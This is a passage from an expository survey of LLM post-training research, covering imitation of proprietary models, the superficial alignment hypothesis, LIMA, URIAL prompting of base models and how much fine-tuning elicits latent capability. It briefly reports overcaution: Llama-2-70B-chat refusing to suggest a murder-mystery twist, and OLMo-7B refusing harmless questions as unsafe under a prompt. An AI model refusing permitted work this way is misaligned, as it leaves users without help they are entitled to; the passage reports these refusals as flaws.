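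In their remedy, Switch Distillation, the student learns from the teacher only on the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most confident, and from the documents on the rest. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, average reasoning scores rose from 26.1% to 44.7%, and factual recall was only a point lower than without a teacher.

### When only text is available

Neither 2026 result applies directly to copying a proprietary model. The imitator can't get the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, so it can't use standard on-policy distillation. Training on the teacher's text is a special case of the forward version, the one that transferred facts well.

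Tang and Yang's teacher models are the best evidence that text alone can add factual knowledge. They learned the five extra tables through ordinary low-rank fine-tuning on written examples, and then scored 100% on single steps. The size of the training set suggests that each table entry appeared hundreds of times. An imitator could repeat a chosen list of facts that often, but not everything a proprietary model knows.

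Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that text-only training may even favour facts over reasoning. In one variant of Switch Distillation, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most likely token, which is closer to the output available to an imitator. Average recall rose by 1.3 points and reasoning fell by 6.4. This is only a partial test, because most of the training signal still came from human-written documents.

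Those documents also protected the students from the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was uncertain about a fact, its probabilities gave a weaker training signal, but the text still contained the correct word. An imitator has only the teacher's answers. If the teacher gives the right name a probability of 0.4, about six in ten sampled answers will state something else, often in equally confident wording. If a student can already produce most common facts, the ones it has left to learn are mainly those about which the teacher is uncertain, and an imitator who buys one answer per question can't tell which answers are wrong.

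## The superficial alignment hypothesis

Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers adds few facts to a student, although heavy repetition can add a few chosen facts. In May 2023, the same month as the first Berkeley paper, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), mostly at Meta, made a broader claim about fine-tuning in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

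"Alignment" here means training a model to act as an assistant. The "subdistribution" is a selection from everything the base model can already write. Its pretraining text includes forum arguments, recipes and short stories, and alignment steers the model towards the kinds that suit a helpful reply. The group also inferred that if alignment is mostly about style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

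### Three claims in one

Raghavendra and colleagues split the hypothesis into three claims:

1. A model's knowledge comes from pretraining.
2. Post-training teaches style and format, and no new capability.
3. A few examples are enough to bring a model to its best performance on a task.

Their wording is stricter than the original. They wrote "entirely" where Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and they applied the third claim to any task, including maths. If a model learns 100 news events through fine-tuning, the strict version of the first claim is false, but the original is barely weakened. The original is hard to refute because nobody has specified how much new knowledge would count against "almost entirely". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats"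 all lack precise definitions, and they offer a formal version of the hypothesis.

The third claim follows from the other two only if the right format is also easy to learn, since a model might need thousands of examples before it reliably used an ability it already had. The third claim also doesn't prove the other two, because a few examples could teach a new skill if the skill were simple.

The imitation studies bear on each claim differently:

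| Claim | Findings from imitation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge comes from pretraining | The Berkeley students' scores rose with a better base model but not with more ChatGPT data | Support, for ordinary amounts of fine-tuning |
| No new capability | Style improved while benchmark scores stayed flat, but other groups' students gained in maths and coding | Mixed, because the gains could be elicitation |
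| A few examples suffice | Ratings levelled off early, but the use of lists kept rising up to 150 million tokens | Some support for ratings, none for capability |

Gudibande and colleagues explicitly agreed with the first claim. Their flat benchmark curves are weaker evidence for the second claim, because a different training recipe might have raised the scores. The third claim is harder to square with their results, since their student models were still learning when to write a list long after 20 million tokens, about 27 times the size of LIMA's training set. Matching one assistant's habits may take more data than learning to behave like an assistant at all.

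### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis with LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a version of LLaMA 65B that they fine-tuned on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, about 750,000 tokens. Meta had pretrained the base model on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly two million times as many.

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
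| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a research dataset | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the authors | 200 | 334 |

The group wanted varied prompts and answers in a uniform style. They took the top answers to highly rated questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and dropped those that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They chose the Reddit stories by hand because popular posts there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it. The wikiHow articles were a fifth of the examples, but they were so long that they supplied about half of the answer tokens, and therefore much more than a fifth of the training signal.

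Much of this material resembled the base model's pretraining data. According to *LLaMA*, the pretraining text included the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, with the answers sorted by score. Because the examples contained little that was new, LIMA is a good test of elicitation but a weaker test of whether a thousand examples can teach a format that pretraining lacks.

The group trained the model for 15 passes through the data, then used 50 development prompts to pick a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. They couldn't rely on prediction error, the usual measure, because it rose on unseen Stack Exchange answers as training went on, even though ChatGPT rated the model's own answers more highly.

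In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. The research team wrote 230 of the prompts and took the other 70 from Reddit. The raters judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that supplied Alpaca's training data. These figures count ties as well as wins, as the Berkeley figure of 70% does, so raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons. GPT-4, used as a judge, chose LIMA's answer over its own in 19% of cases.

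"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also reports its authors' own grades for 50 of the model's answers. They rated half as excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. The test somewhat favored LIMA, because 43 of the 50 prompts had a training example in a similar format. Separate groups of authors wrote the training and test prompts, but the paper admits that contact between the groups left shared assumptions in the data. LIMA did only slightly worse on 20 prompts without a similar training example, where 45% of answers were excellent and 20% failed, though that sample is tiny.

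None of these tests checked answers against an answer key. In one of the paper's sample conversations, LIMA's text first has Neil Armstrong taking the first step on the Moon. A few turns later, when the user asks for a more vivid rewrite of the scene, Buzz Aldrin steps out first and Armstrong follows. A rater comparing two stories could easily miss the error.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

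Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different sets of examples to find out which properties of the data mattered. ChatGPT graded the models' answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

- **Diversity:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples produced better answers than 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The authors acknowledge that the two sources differ in other ways too.
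- **Quality:** filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point.
- **Quantity:** increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no noticeable difference.

The quantity result is the main evidence for the third claim, but the grading scale weakens that evidence considerably. None of the six grade descriptions mentions correctness. The top grade requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists, while a detailed and insightful answer with poor organisation gets a 5. A student model picks up layout early, so a grade that depends on layout should level off early even if the model's maths or factual recall is still improving. The experiment also used the 7B model, and a larger model might have made better use of the extra data.

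The dialogue experiment is more persuasive. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had one prompt and one answer, yet the model could hold a conversation to some extent. In 6 of 10 test conversations, it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained from the base model.

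| | 1,000 examples | With 30 dialogues added |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent replies | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Failed replies | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

Thirty dialogues can't contain much of what a model needs to know about conversation, so it must have learned most of it already. Six further examples similarly improved its ability to write structured documents. After training on items such as a product page with set headings, the model could write a marketing plan with five requested parts, though the data included no marketing plans. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning elicits this kind of ability rather than teaching it. However, web text is full of examples of keeping track of a conversation and following an outline, and neither requires the model to get a difficult answer right.

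### People's answers and a teacher's answers

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, the base model for LIMA, on the 52,000 examples that Taori and colleagues had generated for Alpaca. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained on only 1,000 examples, most of them written by people.

A model trained on human answers can earn high ratings without a proprietary teacher, so high ratings for an imitation model don't show that it learned anything from its teacher that ordinary web pages couldn't have supplied. Such a model is a useful control for the imitation studies, which had no student trained on human answers.

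The comparison between LIMA and Alpaca doesn't establish that human-written training data is better than machine-written data, because the two datasets also differ in variety, filtering and length. LIMA's training answers averaged nearly 700 tokens, while Alpaca's were short, and raters generally favour longer answers. Someone training an imitation model could prompt the teacher model for long, varied answers and filter them just as strictly.

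### Preference ratings as evidence for the hypothesis

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" presents its model's ratings as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the Berkeley imitation models also earned high ratings, with little or no improvement on benchmarks. Treating LIMA's ratings as proof of capability therefore requires explaining why the same kind of rating was misleading for the Berkeley models.

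Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, ran the missing benchmark tests. They fine-tuned two base models from the company MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's single-turn examples. They trained other copies on MosaicML's own instruction data, which has many short factual questions and reading exercises. They tested all the models on 34 benchmarks and had GPT-4 compare how they answered LIMA's test prompts.

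GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained 30B model to one trained on 56,200 instruction examples in 60.7% of comparisons. On the benchmarks, the LIMA-trained model scored higher than the base model but lower than the instruction-trained one, especially in reading comprehension. GPT-4 favoured the LIMA-trained models even on prompts taken from the instruction data, and their answers tended to be wordier and to use more bullet points.

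Yet the same study supports the third claim. A random 1,000 of the 56,200 instruction examples gave the 30B model the same benchmark performance as the full set, and 5,000 of 59,300 did the same for the 7B model. A small number of examples was enough, provided they resembled the test. Jha and colleagues then trained models on a small instruction set combined with LIMA's examples, and these models did well on both kinds of evaluation. They trained each model only once, so small differences may be noise.

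Harder tasks fit the hypothesis less well. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues described earlier, LIMA's examples improved accuracy on GSM8K far less than the same number of maths examples did. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a related test in which researchers gave base models only the superficial part of what their assistant versions had gained from alignment. This made the models safe and non-toxic, but they still scored lower than the fully aligned models on school arithmetic and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

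These gaps count against the idea that alignment is only formatting. They don't prove that post-training created the missing ability, because a model may need more than a change of style to use a skill it already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking whether training made the model more likely to do things it could already do or expanded what it could do.

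### Weak and strong base models

LIMA sounds like good news for cheap fine-tuning and the Berkeley paper like bad news, but the same hypothesis predicts both. Suppose a student's pretraining could support a score of $c_S$ on some test, but the untuned model shows only a fraction $e$ of that. Suppose also that post-training works perfectly and brings out all of it, without adding anything. If the teacher scores $c_T$, fine-tuning closes this share of the gap:

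$$\text{share closed} = \frac{c_S - e\,c_S}{c_T - e\,c_S}$$

With invented numbers, $e = 0.4$ and a teacher that scores 80:

| Base model | Score before | Score after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($c_S = 30$) | 12 | 30 | 26% |
| Strong ($c_S = 75$) | 30 | 75 | 90% |

In both rows, fine-tuning has already done everything the hypothesis allows, so more answers from the teacher would help neither student. An observer would call imitation a failure on the weak base model and conclude that hardly anything else was needed on the strong one.

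LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B, was much stronger than those of the Berkeley student models. With no examples in the prompt, it answers 68.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 50.0% for the 7B model and 56.6% for the 13B. Meta also gave the 65B model a brief round of instruction fine-tuning, which raised its MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%. That is about level with the 67.9% that Wang, Ivison and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, though with a different prompt. On GSM8K, the untuned 65B model was about 25 points behind ChatGPT. A base model can therefore be strong enough in one subject for light fine-tuning to bring it close to ChatGPT's level, but too weak in another.

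*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of base models. Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models with the same architecture on the same 817 maths problems and their detailed solutions. The newer model was pretrained on better data, particularly in maths and code.

| Starting model | AIME 2024, a school competition | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
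| Qwen1.5-32B | 10.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.1% | 94.8% |

Before this training, Qwen2.5 had scored 16.5% and 79.4%. The paper gives no earlier scores for Qwen1.5, so its improvement is unknown. Both models had also already been post-trained as assistants, and that post-training may have differed. Still, a 47-point difference on AIME after identical fine-tuning is hard to explain unless the two models already differed greatly in ability. Raghavendra and colleagues also found, on several tasks, that the better base model stayed ahead however many examples they used.

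The hypothesis also implies that a skill missing from pretraining should take a lot of training to add afterwards. For example, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions had not learned to correct mistakes, and that a short post-training stage couldn't teach it to. Fine-tuning the whole model worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining, which made it effectively more pretraining.

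Treating a base model's ability as a single number $c_S$ leaves out models that can carry out every step of a solution but never put the steps together. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates the question of whether a base model ever produces a complete correct solution from whether it can carry out each individual step. If the model can do both, training only has to make success more frequent, but if it can do neither, it has to acquire the missing steps first.

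Qu built such models in a small artificial task and trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. Some didn't improve because they never produced a correct answer to reward. After a modest number of worked examples of the full combination, reinforcement learning brought large gains. Models like these already have the pieces the hypothesis requires but lack a demonstration of the whole solution, which a teacher's written reasoning can provide.

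## Aligning a base model by prompting alone

If alignment mostly selects a way of writing that the base model already has, a good prompt should turn it into an assistant without further training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They measured how often an aligned model and its base model favour different tokens, then tried to make base models behave like aligned ones with a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens.

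### Where the two models differ

The comparison needs a base model and an aligned version of it, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat.

1. The aligned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the question and the answer so far, and gives every possible next token a probability.
3. The researchers find the rank $\eta$ that the base model gives to the token the aligned model wrote.
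4. They class the token as unshifted if $\eta = 1$, marginal if $\eta$ is 2 or 3, and shifted if the base model ranked it lower than third.

Lin and colleagues compared the tokens that aligned models chose with their base models' rankings. Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the aligned model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In three pairs of models, including Vicuna and its Llama 2 base, only 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the top three. Vicuna imitates ChatGPT, so by this measure imitation changed few of the base model's choices.

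One of their examples asks who created Superman. The chat model's answer opens with "Thank you for asking!", names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and calls them "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the two models gave these probabilities:

| Next token | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (as in "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
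| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The chat model wrote "artists", which the base model ranked third, so the token is marginal. Alignment more than tripled the word's probability, but the base model's first choice would also have been true. Typical shifted tokens include "Thank", "However", "cannot", "sorry" and "Remember". Words that carry the facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches the style of an assistant and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

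### Three examples in place of training

The URIAL prompt starts with general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe. It then gives example answers to three questions: how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style by greeting the user, using numbered lists where they fit, and closing with a summary or an offer of more help. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens and stays the same for every new question.

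GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary questions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The average scores were:

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

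The style of the examples made a large difference. A prompt with plainly written examples raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18, and choosing examples similar to each question from a collection of 800,000 raised it to 3.72. URIAL scored higher with three examples that were unrelated to most of the questions.

The tuned models sometimes lost points because of their training. Mistral's tuned version denied that Facebook had changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name as Meta. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

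URIAL raised GPT-4's factuality rating of Llama-2-7B from 3.14 to 4.16, though the prompt contained almost none of the facts needed. The prompt may have drawn out knowledge the model already had, or GPT-4 may have given credit for a confident, tidy answer, as model judges often do. Lin and colleagues also had people compare 100 pairs of answers. For Mistral, they rated 71% of the pairs equal and preferred URIAL in 20% and the tuned version in 9%. This supports rough parity, but the large share of ties is weak evidence for the same reason as in the Berkeley ratings.

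### Letting the base model write

The token comparison overstates how well the base model would do alone, because the aligned model has already written everything before each token. Once the text reads "created by Jerry", for example, "Siegel" is easy to predict. If each token matched independently 77.7% of the time, a base model writing alone would depart from the aligned model's text after four or five tokens on average, and the rest would be its own. Lin and colleagues also found that shifts became rarer later in an answer, which they took as further evidence that alignment is superficial. The aligned model's earlier text could also explain this, since by then it has established the tone and plan of the answer and perhaps the main fact.

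In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), the base model writes the answer until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. In most cases the aligned model supplied only about 10% of the final tokens, mostly openings, list numbers or transitions. The scores below are averages over eleven tests with known answers.

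| Large base model | Alone | Small helper alone | Together | Large model's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

One test is to join the last letters of several words. Gemma's base model solved 6.7% of these puzzles and its helper solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86%. The base model must have been able to do most of the work and needed help only with getting started. This is better evidence for elicitation than the token counts, because the base model wasn't given a finished answer.

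Llama 3 was an exception. On GSM8K, the 70B base model scored 39.7%, the tuned 8B model 73.3% and the two combined only 68.5%. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's post-training, which targeted maths, coding and reasoning as well as conversational style. On a harder maths test, the tuned 8B model scored 51.9% without examples, while the 70B base model scored 41.4% with them. In this case, the small model had useful ability that neither worked examples nor a few inserted words drew out of the much larger base model.

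### How much a few tokens can change

A small share of changed tokens doesn't imply a small change in ability. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could be very hard to know which moves to change, and how.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured this effect in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They used the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base model wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, but a trained version chose the token wherever its probabilities differed from the base model's by more than a set amount.

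| Trained version | Tokens changed per solution | Base model's accuracy | Accuracy with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |

These changes recovered roughly the full gain from training. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each SimpleRL solution cut accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a reader, so a token that looks merely stylistic can still affect whether the answer is right.

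Where the two models clearly differed, the base model had already ranked the trained model's first choice in its top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. This is also a problem for the 2023 method of Lin and colleagues, which would have classed most of these tokens as unshifted or marginal. But the high ranks fit the superficial alignment hypothesis well, because they suggest that training mostly promoted options that were already likely under the base model.

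Imitation may change a model more than reinforcement learning does. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning, which imitators use, shifted many more token probabilities than reinforcement learning did.

### URIAL on tests with known answers

Fei and colleagues also gave URIAL's prompt to their base models and scored the responses against an answer key. This avoids any bias a judge might have toward the style the prompt specifies.

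| Base model | Test | No examples | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 10.0 | 47.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | MMLU | 26.6 | 63.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | All eleven | 33.8 | 46.6 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | GSM8K | 6.7 | 70.2 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 17.7 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | All eleven | 12.4 | 59.8 | 74.4 |

With prompting alone, the Llama 2 base model nearly matched Meta's tuned version on arithmetic and beat it on MMLU. Its low average comes largely from more unusual tasks, such as tracking a coin through several flips, where it scored 9.2. Gemma's tuned version clearly outscored its prompted base model. The prompt led OLMo-7B to refuse harmless questions as unsafe, and its average fell from 28.9 to 16.2.

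When GPT-4o rated answers to everyday requests, the same prompt scored slightly higher than nudging on Llama 2 and Gemma, even though it trailed nudging by more than 10 points on the benchmarks. A high rating on such requests therefore doesn't show that a prompt has brought out everything the base model can do. Lin and colleagues reported weaknesses in coding and maths, and said these skills might still need training.

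### Newer models and second turns

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models, including the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI let the researchers use. It used MT-Bench, which scores replies out of 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | URIAL, average | Tuned version, average |
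|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The two close results were for Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. Later tuned versions improved a great deal, but the prompted base models did not. *RIDE* (2025), a follow-up that chooses its restyled examples more systematically, reports that a prompted base model beat its tuned version on three datasets, but that model was again the first Mistral-7B.

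GPT-4-Base scored lower than Llama-2-70B with the same prompt, which can't be because GPT-4 knew less. The second turn accounts for 80% of the gap between GPT-4-Base and the finished GPT-4, and for 73% of the gap between Llama-3-70B and its tuned version. All three of URIAL's examples stop after one answer, so none shows how to answer a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues added two-turn examples, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.71, more than half the way to the tuned version's 7.73. Much of the gap therefore arose because the prompt failed to draw out abilities the base models already had, though the first-turn scores of GPT-4-Base and Llama-3-70B also trailed their tuned versions by a point or more.

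Adding single-turn examples to the prompt improved first-turn scores until they levelled off at 10 to 30 examples, but second-turn scores fell. Fine-tuning on the same examples improved both turns, so it generalised to longer conversations better than prompting did. For first turns, prompting was competitive when data was scarce. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result from 20 to 30 examples in the prompt.

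Some of URIAL's success came from the settings for choosing tokens. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always took its most probable token, and penalised repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse when it sampled freely, while the tuned model did well under almost any settings. Tuning apparently works partly by making poor continuations so unlikely that careful settings no longer matter. The three examples therefore explain less of URIAL's success, but this doesn't weaken the superficial alignment hypothesis, since changing the settings teaches the model nothing.

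### Instruction following by accident

When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's examples and kept only the answers, Mistral scored 6.94, almost the same as with both (6.99). With only the questions, it did worse than with no examples. The model seems to need examples of good answers, but can match answers to questions without being shown how.

Hewitt and colleagues had found the same thing through training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers with every prompt left blank. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a model trained on the full prompt-answer pairs, while the untuned model won 2.4%. Before tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than an answer to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after tuning. The untuned model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave other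 kinds of text a higher probability than either answer.

Training on a single unrelated task also produced a general assistant of sorts:

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the LIMA-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% |
| Trained on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% |
| Trained on GSM8K maths solutions | 23.7% |
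| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% |

Asked how US states got their names, the poetry-trained model gave an explanation in prose. Only the chess-trained model kept producing chess games.

The rules come closest to a direct test of how simple the change can be. One makes the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer. Another raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 fixed words and symbols, for example making "I" less likely because base models often began refusals with it. The third discourages repeated words. The base model's probability for each word $w$ after text $x$ is multiplied by a score from the rules:

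$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

The rules contain no facts or examples of good answers. The resulting model was still mediocre. In three quarters of comparisons, a language model judged it worse than a 7B model trained on about 1,000 examples.

These results mean that a base model can start behaving like an assistant after training on almost any orderly text. So when a student model trained on ChatGPT's answers begins to follow instructions, little of that basic change comes from ChatGPT in particular.

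### Assistant text in the pretraining data

All of this depends on the base model having learned only from ordinary text, which is less and less true. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, because Llama and Mistral may have been trained on other models' outputs. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers did not deliberately include instruction data. After training on answers alone, the model had a win rate of 43.7%, so basic instruction following doesn't depend on developers deliberately adding such data.

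Qwen2.5's pretraining data, by contrast, combined web text with question-answer pairs written by the previous generation of Qwen assistants, according to *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025). In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several base models 500 maths questions with no surrounding prompt. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer, and the researchers called it a "nearly pure" base model.

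They also measured how the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model's average on five maths tests depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 38.2 |
| Four worked examples first | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own chat format | 26.5 |
| A description of a user talking to an assistant that reasons before answering | 0.0 |

Examples usually improve a base model's performance, but here they reduced it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen questions followed directly by answers in pretraining, which would make it partly an assistant already. The same weights scored anywhere from 0 to 38 depending on the prompt, so a score from a single prompt can be a very poor measure of a base model's ability.

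This complicates the newer evidence, because Qwen2.5 was the base model in the main experiments of *Sparse but Critical* and the stronger of the two models in the LIMO comparison. It may have needed only small changes to solve hard problems partly because its pretraining data already included an assistant's worked solutions. In that case, its capabilities would still have come from pretraining, but it could have learned some of them from another model's answers. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would not detect that transfer, because it happened before the first measurement.

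*FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning ordinary web documents into instructions and answers, then pretraining models with 1.8 billion parameters on up to about 300 billion tokens of them. All the training data for these models is therefore in the format that alignment is supposed to teach.

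## How much post-training a capability needs

A base model that solves arithmetic problems after reading three examples presumably already had the ability. This is less clear for a model that needs fine-tuning on 100 examples, or on 10,000. Disputes about whether imitation elicits an ability or adds one are often about how much training a model can need and still count as having had the ability beforehand.

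### What it means to have a capability

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Under this definition, whether a capability is judged latent depends on how hard someone looks for the right prompt. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes cases where fine-tuning only adds a "wrapper", a small transformation around a capability from pretraining. Removing the wrapper restores the original behaviour.

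The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt an account of human ability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, the account holds that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. It isn't obvious that a model can try, so Harding and Sharadin ask whether its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model would still output 57 if 23 were changed to 24, so the answer is no evidence that it can add.

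On this account, a prompt is a test condition, like good lighting for inspecting a vase. If the model succeeds reliably under some such conditions, it has the ability. Fine-tuning, strictly speaking, produces a different model. But Harding and Sharadin accept that if fine-tuning succeeds with very little compute relative to the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the compute needed.

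*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) measures how far a model is from a behaviour, rather than only whether the model is capable of it. It uses soft prompts, which are lists of numbers optimised by training and given to the model in place of words. The "conditional distance" to a behaviour is the smallest number of these artificial tokens that reaches a given level of performance. A 410-million-parameter model needed only four artificial tokens to repeat a single token almost perfectly, but 64 to repeat a nine-token string that well. Nordby avoided adapters such as LoRA because they change the model's internal workings and might add a capability instead of revealing one.

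### Accuracy as the examples increase

Raghavendra and colleagues counted training examples. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples, or fewer where a dataset ran out. The tests covered maths (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval+), instruction following (IFEval) and multi-step questions (SubQA). In each case the score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

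$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. Ten times as many examples multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$, wherever the model starts. The fitted constants for Llama 3 8B give these scores:

| Task | $a$ | $b$ | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 35% |
| Multi-step questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 34% |
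| Instruction following | 31.06 | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 21% |
| Coding | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 10% |

The measured maths score at 1,000 examples was 46.5%, close to the curve. The score on multi-step questions was 36%, well above the curve, though that test has only 100 questions. Scores followed a similar trend on GSM1k, a separate maths benchmark, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the rise.

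The formula can't hold indefinitely, since the maths curve passes 100% at about 280,000 examples. Each curve is also fitted to only about half a dozen dataset sizes, so other smooth curves might fit equally well. The models with more data also trained for longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra updates. Based on the batch sizes in the paper, an 8B model received about 150 updates with 100 examples and about 1,400 with the full 7,500 maths examples.

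The group then had GPT-4o label the wrong answers of Llama 3 8B and 70B for errors of format, reasoning and, in maths, calculation. One answer could have several kinds of error. Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, when the models were writing their sub-questions and marking the final answer in the same format as the training data. Reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the amount of data grew.

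For the 8B model, reasoning errors also tracked the total number of mistakes more closely ($r^2$ of 0.98 in maths and 0.99 on multi-step questions) than format errors did (0.93 and 0.83). I would give these correlations little weight because they compare only four levels of training, and most wrong answers contain a reasoning error almost by definition. The maths prompt also told GPT-4o that the answer was incorrect before asking it to look for faulty reasoning.

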